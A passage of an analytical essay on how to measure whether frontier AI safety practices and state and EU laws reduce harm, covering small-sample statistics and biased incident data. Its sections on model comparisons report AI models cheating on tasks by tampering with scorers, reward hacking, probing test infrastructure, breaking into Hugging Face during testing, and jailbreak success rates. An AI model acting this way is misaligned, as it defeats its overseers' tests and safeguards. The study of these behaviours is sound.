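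Companies may also try to avoid the thresholds. Brookings reports a concern that they will keep their training just under the computing threshold or arrange their operations to stay under the revenue threshold. If the companies that do this are the ones least interested in safety, those just below a threshold will be less careful than those just above it, and the comparison will overstate the law's effect. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, shows that legislators blocked two of the easier ways to do this by counting later modifications towards a model's computing total and affiliates' revenue towards a company's. A developer can still stop training early. An unusually large number of models just below 10²⁶ operations would be a warning sign, but there are so few models of that size that chance could produce or hide such a cluster.

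Bargaining also helped determine the revenue line. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, and they also dropped a requirement for independent audits. This is harmless if the companies now close to $500 million had no influence on the change, but if one of them lobbied for it, the line's position is partly that company's own choice.

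Finally, several duties start at each threshold, so regression discontinuity could estimate only their combined effect. In California, for example, a developer above the revenue threshold must publish a safety framework and comply with it, summarise its risk assessments in public, and regularly report to the state on the risks of using its models internally.

The computing line also distorts incident counts. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but developers below 10²⁶ operations don't have to. Official figures would therefore show more incidents above the computing line even if harm were the same on both sides. The revenue line doesn't have this problem among frontier developers. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the same division of duties in New York.

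### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It required all frontier developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only large frontier developers had to have a framework. The law did not affect developers below its computing threshold.

The law is a weak instrument for having a framework because, according to its own findings, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. It is more promising as an instrument for outside testing. Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model, though the law doesn't require them to use any. Some companies might commission outside evaluations to avoid the embarrassment of reporting none. However, the same companies took on all the law's other duties on the same day, so the exclusion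 condition probably fails. Europe's rules for general-purpose models had also taken effect five months earlier.

An analyst could still learn whether the law improved the frameworks themselves by scoring versions from before and after it on the same criteria. The earlier versions should predate September 2025, when the governor signed the law. The scores would measure the quality of the documents, not whether harm fell.

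New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. For companies that already comply with California's law, it adds registration, a new oversight office and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Almost no large developer will be outside the law to serve as a comparison, since the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Comparing New York with other states won't help either, because developers generally offer the same models everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws a de facto national standard for this reason.

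The timing is also poor. Illinois's law takes effect on the same day as New York's, with its own 72-hour deadline, and the companies that signed the White House agreement promised to hire auditors by the day before. If the number of incidents falls in early 2027, nobody will be able to tell which change was responsible. State officials may still be able to tell whether the time between an incident and its first report shortens once the 72-hour deadlines apply.

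Illinois offers the best opportunity to study auditing, at least in principle. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the state's audit and framework duties for large frontier developers both begin on January 1, 2028. Companies under California's law will already have had a similar framework duty for two years, so the audit is the main change for them. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less are exempt and could serve as a comparison group.

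The White House agreement may spoil this opportunity. If its signatories keep their promise, they will already have had auditors for a year when the Illinois duty begins, so the law will change adoption only at large developers outside the agreement. The kind of audit also limits what an analyst could learn. Under an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors would have to check whether a developer has complied with the law and assess its internal controls, but not search the model for unknown dangers, as outside testers do.

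Companies that grow past $500 million later will provide further cases, because their first audit is due 90 days after they qualify as large. An analyst could compare each newly covered company with companies still below the threshold. But a company reaches the threshold by growing, and growth also changes its users, staff and products.

People outside government will not be able to use the official incident data from any of the three laws to compare developers, because the states will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The totals may also be close to zero. A critical safety incident must involve death, injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means serious harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. Most everyday harm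 from chatbots would not count.

### European duties for general-purpose models

Under the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, a model's compliance deadline depends on its release date. The rules began to apply on August 2, 2025, but according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models already on the market by the first date into compliance. Two models that one company released a few weeks apart could therefore have deadlines two years apart. Comparing them would hold the company's size, country and safety culture constant, which no comparison between companies can do.

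Companies choose their release dates, which weakens this comparison. A developer with a risky model had a reason to release it by July 2025. If developers did this, the older group would contain more risky models even if the duties had no effect on safety. A developer's new risk team would probably also work on both its older and newer models, which would hide some of the team's benefit. And companies replace models so quickly that many of the older ones may be withdrawn before their deadline.

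The Commission's power to enforce the rules began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did. Comparing developers' practices around the two dates could in principle show how much difference the threat of a penalty makes, but OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before the second date. A developer that tightened its controls that summer may have been responding partly or wholly to the break-in.

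Europe's computing threshold is less useful for studying safety practices. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* puts it at 10²³ operations for models that can generate language, a thousandth of the American figure. Many more developers have models near that size, but the duties that begin there mainly concern transparency and copyright. Only developers of the most advanced or influential models must assess and reduce serious risks.

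Even under the law, companies still choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, so self-selection also affects comparisons of signatories with non-signatories. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reports that Meta had refused to sign before the duties began.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees, so the company switched off both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that some trusted American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June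 26, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring both models on July 1.

Anthropic did not choose this sudden change, but it was related to the company's own risk. The government cited national security. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) says Anthropic had examined an alleged method of defeating its safeguards and found only minor weaknesses. Safeguards may also have changed before the models returned. In Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, the commerce secretary says Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks and to tell the government about malicious activity. If the models caused fewer incidents in July than in May, these commitments might be the reason, or some customers might not have returned.

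The withdrawal can show where users go when they lose access to a model, but not whether any safety practice works, because it removed models and did not add a practice. Customers had no control over the timing, and Anthropic's other models and competitors' existing models stayed available. An analyst with usage records could compare customers who had relied on the withdrawn models with similar customers who had not, before and after June 12. Suppose, using invented figures, that for every 100 hours of lost use, the first group spent 65 more hours on Anthropic's other models and 25 more on competitors' models, and the remaining 10 were not replaced. A quarter of the lost use would then have moved to other developers, which would help in judging how much misuse might move when one developer tightens its safeguards.

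That estimate would need two corrections. First, OpenAI was then limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, also at the government's request, so fewer people could switch to it than otherwise might have. Second, people intent on misuse may behave differently from ordinary customers. Someone blocked by safeguards has a reason to look for the most permissive alternative, while a company that has lost its coding tool wants the most capable one.

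### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Economists have already studied an earlier withdrawal. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access in late April. The authority's reasons were unrelated to how much code Italian programmers were writing, so the ban is a good natural experiment for studying ChatGPT's effect on programmers. All three analyses below used difference-in-differences on public activity at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

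The earliest study of Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban came out within weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, over 8,000 in all. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about 50% for the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Those who listed no organisation showed no such fall, and broader measures of activity did not change significantly in either group.

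A year later, the same economists replaced that version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which added Spain, enlarged the sample to over 36,000 people and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They found no significant overall effect on output. Among less experienced programmers, the share of days active was 1.9 percentage points higher than expected, from a base of about 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The economists suggest that ChatGPT may have been making errors that beginners couldn't detect.

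In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban over 16 weeks, with 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. They found that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4% and that access to it raised beginners' productivity the most, which is nearly the opposite of the earlier result.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short a period, because programmers plan, write, test and revise their work over weeks. That is plausible, but a longer period also leaves more time for other events to affect only one country. The studies also measured output differently. One recorded whether a programmer did anything productive on a given day, while the other combined new projects, code changes and proposed changes. The 2024 study's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9% in the share of active days. A fall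 of 6.4% lies outside that range, but programmers could have been active on as many days while doing less on each. The event was outside anyone's control, but it did not settle the question because researchers still had to choose the period, the comparison countries and the outcome.

The ban also didn't stop everyone from using ChatGPT. Searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, jumped in Italy within days, and similar tools such as GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard remained available. The analyses therefore estimate the effect of banning ChatGPT, which is smaller than the effect of losing it if many people evaded the ban. To estimate the effect of losing it, an analyst needs a Wald ratio, which divides the change in output by the change in the share of people using ChatGPT. In an invented example, if the ban lowered that share among programmers from 30% to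 20% and lowered average output by 1%, output fell by 10% among those who stopped. GitHub's records don't show who used ChatGPT, so they can't be used to calculate the change in share.

The estimates look precise because the sample includes tens of thousands of programmers, but they depend on one ban in one country. Anything else that affected Italian programmers that April would bias all the results in the same direction, whatever the sample size. Kreitmeir and Raschky checked for this by repeating the analysis with two false start dates for the ban, one a week earlier and one before Easter 2022. Neither produced a similar pattern.

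### Limits on minors' use of chatbots

Rules that protect only some users could support a stronger design. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a separate New York law, due to take effect on June 1, 2027, that restricts manipulative or deceptively human-like chatbot responses to minors. An analyst could compare changes among a chatbot's teenage users in New York with changes among its teenage users in neighbouring states. Because both groups would use the same product, differences between developers in size, model and safety culture could not distort the comparison.

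If the law's protection ends at 18, users' ages also provide a threshold with thousands of people on either side, unlike the $500 million line. Users can't choose their date of birth, but teenagers can lie about it, and a chatbot that relies on the age they enter would leave some of them unprotected. Turning 18 also changes other things, such as whether someone lives with their parents. The analyst could check for this by looking for the same jump at 18 in states without the law.

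Both designs depend on how developers respond. If a company gives the New York version to every American user, or to adults as well as minors, the groups being compared will have the same chatbot. The comparison will then show no difference, even if the new version prevents a great deal of harm.

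## The objection that there are too few developers

New York's law on minors would let an analyst compare thousands of teenagers who use the same chatbot. But most safety practices apply to a whole company, and perhaps ten companies build the models that could do the most damage. A sceptic can accept the reasoning behind matching, difference-in-differences and natural experiments and still conclude that there are too few of these companies for any of the methods to isolate the effect of one practice.

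With so few companies, chance can easily produce a large difference between adopters and non-adopters. Companies also adopt several practices at once, so nobody can tell which one mattered. And because they compete with and copy one another, a practice at one company affects harm at the others, so the others no longer show what would have happened without it. Solving one of these problems tends to make another worse. Excluding the companies that adopted several practices at once, and the rivals that the practice affected, may leave only two or three. Adding smaller companies brings in developers that have little in common with the largest. On this view, better statistical methods won't help, because the available data can't show what effect a practice had.

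### How much nine developers can show

Randomisation inference, devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, quantifies the problem of luck. The analyst first assumes that the practice made no difference to any developer's incident rate. Each developer would then have had the same rate whichever developers adopted the practice, so the analyst can calculate the comparison for every other possible set of adopters. The p-value is the share of all possible sets, including the real one, for which the comparison favours the practice at least as much as it does for the real set.

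In an invented example, nine developers have rates of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 incidents per million user-months, and three of them are adopters. There are (9 × 8 × 7) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 84 ways to pick three developers from nine. If the adopters are those with rates of 2, 3 and 4, they average 3 and the rest average 7.5. None of the other 83 sets has an average that low, so the p-value is 1/84, or about 0.012. If the adopters have rates of 2, 4 and 6 instead, they still average 3 fewer incidents than the rest, but seven of the 84 sets, including this one, average 4 or less. The p-value is then 7/84, or about 0.083, which is above the conventional limit of 0.05.

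| Developers | Adopters | Possible sets of adopters | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 3 | 84 | 0.012 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 3 | 455 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |

If only one of nine developers adopts a practice, or only one doesn't, the comparison can't reach a p-value of 0.05, however large the difference in outcomes. Including 15 developers would help, and that number is realistic. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a platform run by Concordia AI that tracks models from 15 leading developers.

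Even when a small p-value is possible, the test may miss a real benefit. Suppose incident rates vary between developers with a standard deviation of 2 for reasons unrelated to the practice. With three adopters and six non-adopters, a standard one-sided test would detect a true reduction of 2 only about a third of the time. The reduction would have to be about 4 to be detected 80% of the time. If the true reduction were 2, a statistically significant estimate would probably exaggerate it, because an estimate would usually have to be at least 2.7 to be significant.

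The figure of 0.012 is also correct only if every set of three developers was equally likely to adopt. Suppose the developers with rates of 2, 3 and 4 are careful companies that each had an 80% chance of adopting, while each of the other six had a 10% chance. If exactly three developers adopt, there is about a 65% chance that they are the three careful ones, even if the practice has no effect. Randomisation inference accounts for chance but not for selection bias, which the analyst has to remove in some other way first.

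### Why the usual standard errors fail

Analysts usually have more than nine numbers. Two years of monthly figures from nine developers make 216 incident rates, but a company that has a bad March will probably have a bad April for the same reasons. Clustered standard errors allow for this by letting each developer's figures be related to one another in any way. They work well when there are many adopters and many non-adopters, but can fail badly when there are few of either.

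The failure is easiest to see with one adopter. The formula estimates how much luck affects adopters' results from how far those results lie from their average. With only one adopter, that distance is zero, so the formula estimates the effect of luck as zero. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated comparisons with 100 untreated units and a treatment that had no effect. A test that should wrongly find an effect 5% of the time did so 84% of the time with one treated unit, 35% with two, 22% with three and 15% with five. Clustering standard errors by unit in a simple difference-in-differences study is almost the same calculation, so they advise researchers not to report clustered standard errors when only one cluster is treated.

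Other methods do better, though each needs its own assumptions or is less able to detect an effect. The jackknife recalculates the estimate nine times, leaving out a different developer each time, and measures uncertainty by how much the estimate changes. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) reports a result by the econometrician Bruce Hansen that one version never understates the uncertainty on average, however few adopters there are. With one adopter, though, this version can't find a significant effect, because leaving that developer out leaves no adopters. The formula then sets the estimate to zero, which makes the standard error about as large as the original estimate.

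The wild cluster bootstrap builds artificial datasets in which the practice has no effect. The analyst fits a model that omits the practice and records how far each figure lies from the model's prediction. The analyst then tosses a coin for each developer to decide whether to keep all its deviations or reverse their signs, re-estimates the effect on each new dataset, and counts how often chance produces a result as extreme as the real one. With nine developers, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of signs. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, recommend including this method in most studies with clustered data. Roth and colleagues cite simulations in which it worked with as few as five clusters, and others in which it did poorly because few clusters were treated. *Randomization Inference* (2024) adds that with few clusters, the method appears to require them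 to be alike in rather restrictive ways.

Permutation tests apply Fisher's reshuffling to non-randomised data. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann, 2018) presents a version that performs well with only three treated and three untreated clusters, if each cluster is large. But there are only 20 ways to split six developers into two groups of three, so the p-value can reach 0.05 only if the actual split favours the adopters more than any of the other 19 would.

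Permutation tests also tend to assume that chance affects adopters and non-adopters about equally, but AI developers differ too much in size for this to hold. Suppose every developer has a true rate of 5 incidents per million user-months. A company with 100 million user-months would have about 500 incidents, give or take 22, so its observed rate would usually be within about 0.2 of 5. A company with 1 million user-months would have about 5 incidents, give or take 2.2. If the small company is the only adopter and the other eight are large, it will have the lowest rate close to half the time, rather than the one time in nine that the test assumes.

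An analyst can avoid comparing unlike companies by comparing the adopter's change with its own usual fluctuations. Alvarez and colleagues explain that this typically requires many periods of data before adoption and an outcome that behaves stably over time. With one quarter of data after adoption, a simple version would need 19 quarters before it to reach the 0.05 significance level, but ChatGPT has been public for only 16 quarters.

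### Counting models instead of companies

One reply to this objection is that there are many models, even if there are few developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has reports on 78 models and measures how often 20 of them cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times.

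| Developer | Share of runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Claude Opus 5 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 50.9% |

The gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is nearly 55 percentage points, wider than the 50 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. An analyst who chose one model to represent each company could rank Google third or last of the four, depending on the model. Unless Google changed its company-wide practices between the two models, they can't explain the gap. Some other difference must explain it, such as the models' size, generation or training, and similar differences could also explain gaps between companies.

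Testing many models does not provide as many independent pieces of evidence about company practices. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, evaluated 13 models, but they came from only four developers. MacKinnon and colleagues give a formula, the Moulton factor, for how much such grouping increases the variance of an estimate:

Moulton factor = 1 + (M − 1)ρ

M is the number of models per company, and ρ is the correlation between results for models from the same company. If 20 models come from four companies, five from each, and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 3. The 20 models are then equivalent to about seven independent ones, or to four if ρ is 1.

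There are signs that ρ is well above zero. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, models from the same company also cheat in similar ways. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Anthropic's Claude models got around the restrictions of their test environment. The institute concluded that training techniques substantially influence cheating, and a company's models tend to share these techniques.

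The reply still fails even though the wide spread among Google's models suggests a lower ρ. Suppose companies' true averages have a standard deviation of 10, and models within each company have a standard deviation of 20. With one model per company, the companies' measured averages have a standard deviation of √(10² + 20²), or about 22. This falls to about 14 with four models each and 10.2 with 100. It can't fall below 10, because testing more Google models improves the estimate of Google's average but doesn't add another company.

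The unit of analysis should therefore match the level at which the company decides. If a company publishes one framework for all its models, the unit is the company. If it decides model by model, as Google does with outside testing, the analyst can use models as units if they account for differences in capability, though the result would still describe only one company.

### Comparing versions of one model

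Two versions of a model that differ in only one respect provide much better evidence. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models against attackers who kept trying over several messages. Attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Switching the mode on lowered the success rate by 44.83 percentage points in an otherwise identical test. That drop is more than half the range across all 15 models, which ran from 7.89% to 88.30%. By contrast, the rates for Anthropic's Claude models all fell between 11.16% and 16.20%.

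In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. As the instructions against cheating became stricter, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Differences between companies can't explain this fall, because each model is compared with itself. But stricter instructions increased cheating in four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure.

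Researchers can study training in the same way. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training a model to exploit scoring rules on tasks where this did minor harm. The model then exploited scoring rules much more often on tasks where the harm was serious.

Models already on the market allow rougher comparisons. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* scores models out of 100. It gives Grok 4.20 a score of 71 and Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent 60, and it gives DeepSeek V3.2 a score of 73 and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale 65. The developers may have changed several things between versions, so these gaps don't show the effect of any one change.

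Developers can switch on a reasoning mode for one copy of a model, but they can't do the same with an audit or a bug bounty. They could still keep a copy from before an audit and run the same tests on it and on the version with the auditors' fixes, which would show how much the fixes improved the test results. This comparison would miss any effect of the audit on how employees work, and an audit might have a different effect at another company.

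### Practices that come in bundles

Suppose that four developers have both an auditor and a bug bounty and average 5 incidents per million user-months, while five have neither and average 8. Even with no selection bias, we can conclude only that the two practices together prevented 3 incidents per million user-months. The auditor might have prevented all 3, or the auditor might have prevented 1 and the bounty 2, or the auditor might have prevented 4 while the bounty caused 1. Statisticians call the two practices collinear, and data from more developers that have both or neither won't separate their effects.

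One exception to the pattern makes it possible to estimate the two effects separately, but the estimates depend heavily on a single company's rate in one year. If one of the five has a bounty without an auditor and a rate of 7, while the other four stay at 8, a regression estimates that the bounty prevents 1 incident and the auditor 2. If bad luck had raised that company's rate to 9, the regression would estimate that the bounty causes 1 incident and the auditor prevents 4.

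Each safety framework combines several practices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies nine elements that these frameworks tend to share, including internal and external oversight and a process for updating the policy. A regression that estimated a baseline and a separate effect for each element would have ten unknowns, so with nine developers it would have no unique answer, even if every developer had adopted a different mixture. METR finds substantial differences between the policies, but nine developers are too few to tell which differences matter.

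The effect of the whole bundle is still worth estimating if selection bias can be dealt with. A legislator who plans to require both an auditor and a bounty needs only the combined figure of 3. An analyst who assumes that neither practice causes harm can also say that each prevents between 0 and 3.

Looking at which kinds of harm fell can also help show whether a practice caused the change. If a bounty covers only security flaws, as xAI's does by excluding the model's behaviour, it is unlikely to reduce the number of harmful images the model produces. If harmful images fell but security breaches did not, that would be evidence that something other than the bounty caused the fall. This comparison requires counting each kind of incident separately, which divides an already small number of incidents into smaller groups.

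### When one developer's practice changes harm at another

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get past the safeguards of four leading models. It argues in the title of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. Differences in cost give attackers a reason to switch to a less guarded model, but the leaderboard doesn't measure how many do. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is better evidence of how ordinary customers behave than of how misusers do.

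Safety improvements can also spread between developers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results, so each could learn from flaws the other found. Gray Swan's tracker provides some outside testing even for developers that never asked for it. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the scores will start a "race to the top", iAfrica reports. If they do, non-adopters will become safer partly because of testing, and comparing them with adopters will hide that benefit.

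In the invented example below, developers A and B have the same amount of use and 10 incidents each. A then adopts a practice that prevents 4 of its incidents. Under displacement, 3 of the 4 blocked misusers succeed with B's model instead. Under diffusion, B copies what A learned and prevents 3 of its own incidents.

| | A after | B after | Difference-in-differences estimate | Change in total harm |
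|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 6 | 10 | −4 | −4 |
| Displacement | 6 | 13 | −7 | −1 |
| Diffusion | 6 | 7 | −1 | −7 |

Displacement makes the practice appear to prevent 7 incidents when it prevents only 1 across society, and diffusion makes it appear to prevent 1 when it prevents 7. If both occurred on this scale, B would still have 10 incidents and the comparison would look as if there had been no spillover.

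A scandal at one company can also change how every company behaves. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that the episode showed how dangerous behaviour can emerge in testing itself. That concerns every company that tests its models, and if rivals tightened their controls in response, researchers could no longer use them to estimate what would have happened without the break-in. A later section discusses similar reputational spillovers in the chemical industry. Shared shocks also reduce the effective sample size, since nine companies reacting to the same event may provide little more evidence than one. Clustered standard errors don't account for this because they assume that developers are independent.

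Testing capacity also links companies. Axios reports that some testers had only days to examine a model before release, down from weeks. If developers compete for the same few testers, one company's decision to adopt testing could make another's less thorough.

Spillovers don't invalidate Fisher's test of whether the practice had any effect on anyone. If the practice had no effect, there was nothing to spill over, and the 84 comparisons are still correct. But a small p-value would not show whether the practice prevented harm or moved it elsewhere.

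To separate the practice's direct effect from displacement, an analyst would need a non-adopter unaffected by spillovers. Suppose developer C is similar to A and B, except that its model is no use to the people A has blocked. C's incidents stay at 10 while B's rise to 13. Comparing A with C gives the direct effect of −4, and comparing B with C gives the displacement of +3. With only nine or ten developers, there may be no company like C. The analyst could then compare total harm across the industry before and after A adopts the practice. This would capture both prevented and displaced incidents, but there would be no comparison group to show what else had changed.

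## Whether harm is measured alike at every developer

Even with hundreds of developers and no spillovers, a comparison can be wrong if incidents are more likely to come to light at some developers than at others. Matching, difference-in-differences and natural experiments all assume that the incident rate measures the same thing for adopters and non-adopters. But outside testing, bug bounties and monitoring work largely by finding problems, so a company that adopts one of them may report more incidents even if fewer occur. Assigning the practice randomly wouldn't solve this, because the companies assigned to adopt it would still start looking harder for problems.

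In this invented example, two developers have the same amount of use.

| | True incidents | Share found | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 60 | One half | 30 |
| Non-adopter | 100 | One fifth | 20 |

The adopter has 40% fewer incidents but reports 50% more. In general,

Reported ratio = true ratio × detection ratio

which here is 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5. An analyst who knew that the adopter was 2.5 times as likely to find an incident could divide by 2.5 and recover the truth. Outsiders rarely know this.

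Matching developers on size or revenue doesn't correct for differences in detection that the practice itself causes. Difference-in-differences works, in percentage terms, if each developer's detection rate stays constant. Suppose adoption cuts a developer's incidents from 100 to 60. If the developer detects a fifth of them both before and after, its reported incidents fall from 20 to 12, which is the correct 40% (though the absolute fall is 8 instead of 40). If adoption raises its detection rate to a half, reported incidents rise from 20 to 30. A natural experiment has the same weakness, because a law that makes companies monitor their models changes both harm and detection.

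Some researchers would report the answer as a range. If the adopter finds between 30% and 70% of its incidents, its true number is between 43 and 100. If the non-adopter finds between 10% and 40%, its true number is between 50 and 200. The adopter could then have anywhere from about a fifth as many incidents as the non-adopter to twice as many.

### Companies that look harder find more

Reports of child sexual abuse material show how much a company's count can depend on whether it searches. NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such reports, received 67,000 linked to generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, none with information that investigators could act on. According to Stanford CIS, Amazon had scanned its training data for copies of known images, and the company said that none of the 380,000 reports it sent in the first half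 of 2025 concerned AI-generated material. Ranking companies by these reports would put Amazon last because it searched, and a company that never searched would appear to have no problem.

Harm can be measured unevenly even when the law requires companies to report it. American carmakers must report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. NHTSA says that some companies supply fuller data sooner because their vehicles send it automatically, but that in other cases a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the car's owner gets in touch. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes a fatal crash in San Antonio that Ford discovered two weeks later from a social media post. The figures also don't account for how many vehicles each company has on the road or how far they travel,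 so they can't be used to compare manufacturers' safety, as National Law Review reported when the first year's data came out.

### Missing usage figures

Incident counts that aren't adjusted for usage favour small developers. Suppose a large developer has 800 incidents in 400 million user-months and a small one has 40 in 4 million. The small developer has one-twentieth as many incidents, but its rate of 10 per million user-months is five times the large developer's rate of 2.

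Few developers publish the figures needed for such a calculation. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies on OpenAI's figures to estimate how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when Americans turn to them for support. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The paper applies that percentage to an estimate of all American chatbot users, then uses OpenAI's figures on how often its models responded badly.

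| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

The database entries increased sixfold, while the estimated share of bad responses fell by almost half. The estimates are rough, and Mengesha and colleagues put only a 59% probability on use having grown while harm per conversation fell. The estimates also can't show which developer is safer, because Mengesha and colleagues apply OpenAI's percentages to every company. As of May 2026, Google had not published the equivalent figure for Gemini.

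Even when incident counts exist, how developers compare depends on the denominator. Suppose two developers each have 50 incidents in 10 million user-months, but one developer's users hold 20 conversations a month and the other's hold 100. Their rates per user-month are equal, but the first developer's rate per conversation is five times the second's. Users also bring different problems to different products. A coding assistant will have fewer conversations about suicide than a companion chatbot, however well either one handles them.

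Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the company with the best data for judging its safety also has the most interest in the result. One of the better comparisons in automated driving, covering 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver, was possible because Waymo had its own mileage records. Lin and colleagues don't think this conflict of interest invalidates the study, but they call for open methods and, where feasible, independent replication.

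### Incident databases and the press

Most public counts of AI incidents come from news reports. The AI Incident Database relies on contributors who mainly submit articles they happen to read. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, the database held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named people had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

An incident must pass through six stages to enter such a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record of it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. Small differences at each stage multiply. If 80% of one developer's incidents pass each stage and 60% of another's do, 26% of the first developer's incidents reach the database, compared with fewer than 5% of the second's. The first developer then appears more than five times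 as dangerous, even if both have the same true rate of incidents.

A chatbot reply that goes viral in English is likely to be recorded, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain neighbourhoods in a country where few people speak English is unlikely to be. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the four developers with outside testing on record all belong to American companies, and three of the five without it are Chinese. This uneven coverage would therefore make outside testing look worse than it is.

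News databases can also overcount incidents. The OECD's monitor uses software to group news articles into events, and it may count one event as separate incidents if articles about it were published more than four days apart. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matches there for American self-harm cases in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

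One remedy is to adjust for public attention. Abraham and colleagues include Google search volumes in their model of incident trends, and an estimate of how long reports take to appear. Adjusting for searches should help when attention rises for reasons unrelated to harm, such as the launch of a popular product. But a serious incident also makes people search, so the adjustment may remove some of the real increase in harm.

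Companies' own disclosures also leave out many harms. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that the companies involved made to American investors before and after each one. For half of the incidents, the company never disclosed that type of risk, and companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news media or democratic processes. An analyst who replaced press reports with these filings would mostly see the harms that cost companies money.

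### A study of 480 incidents

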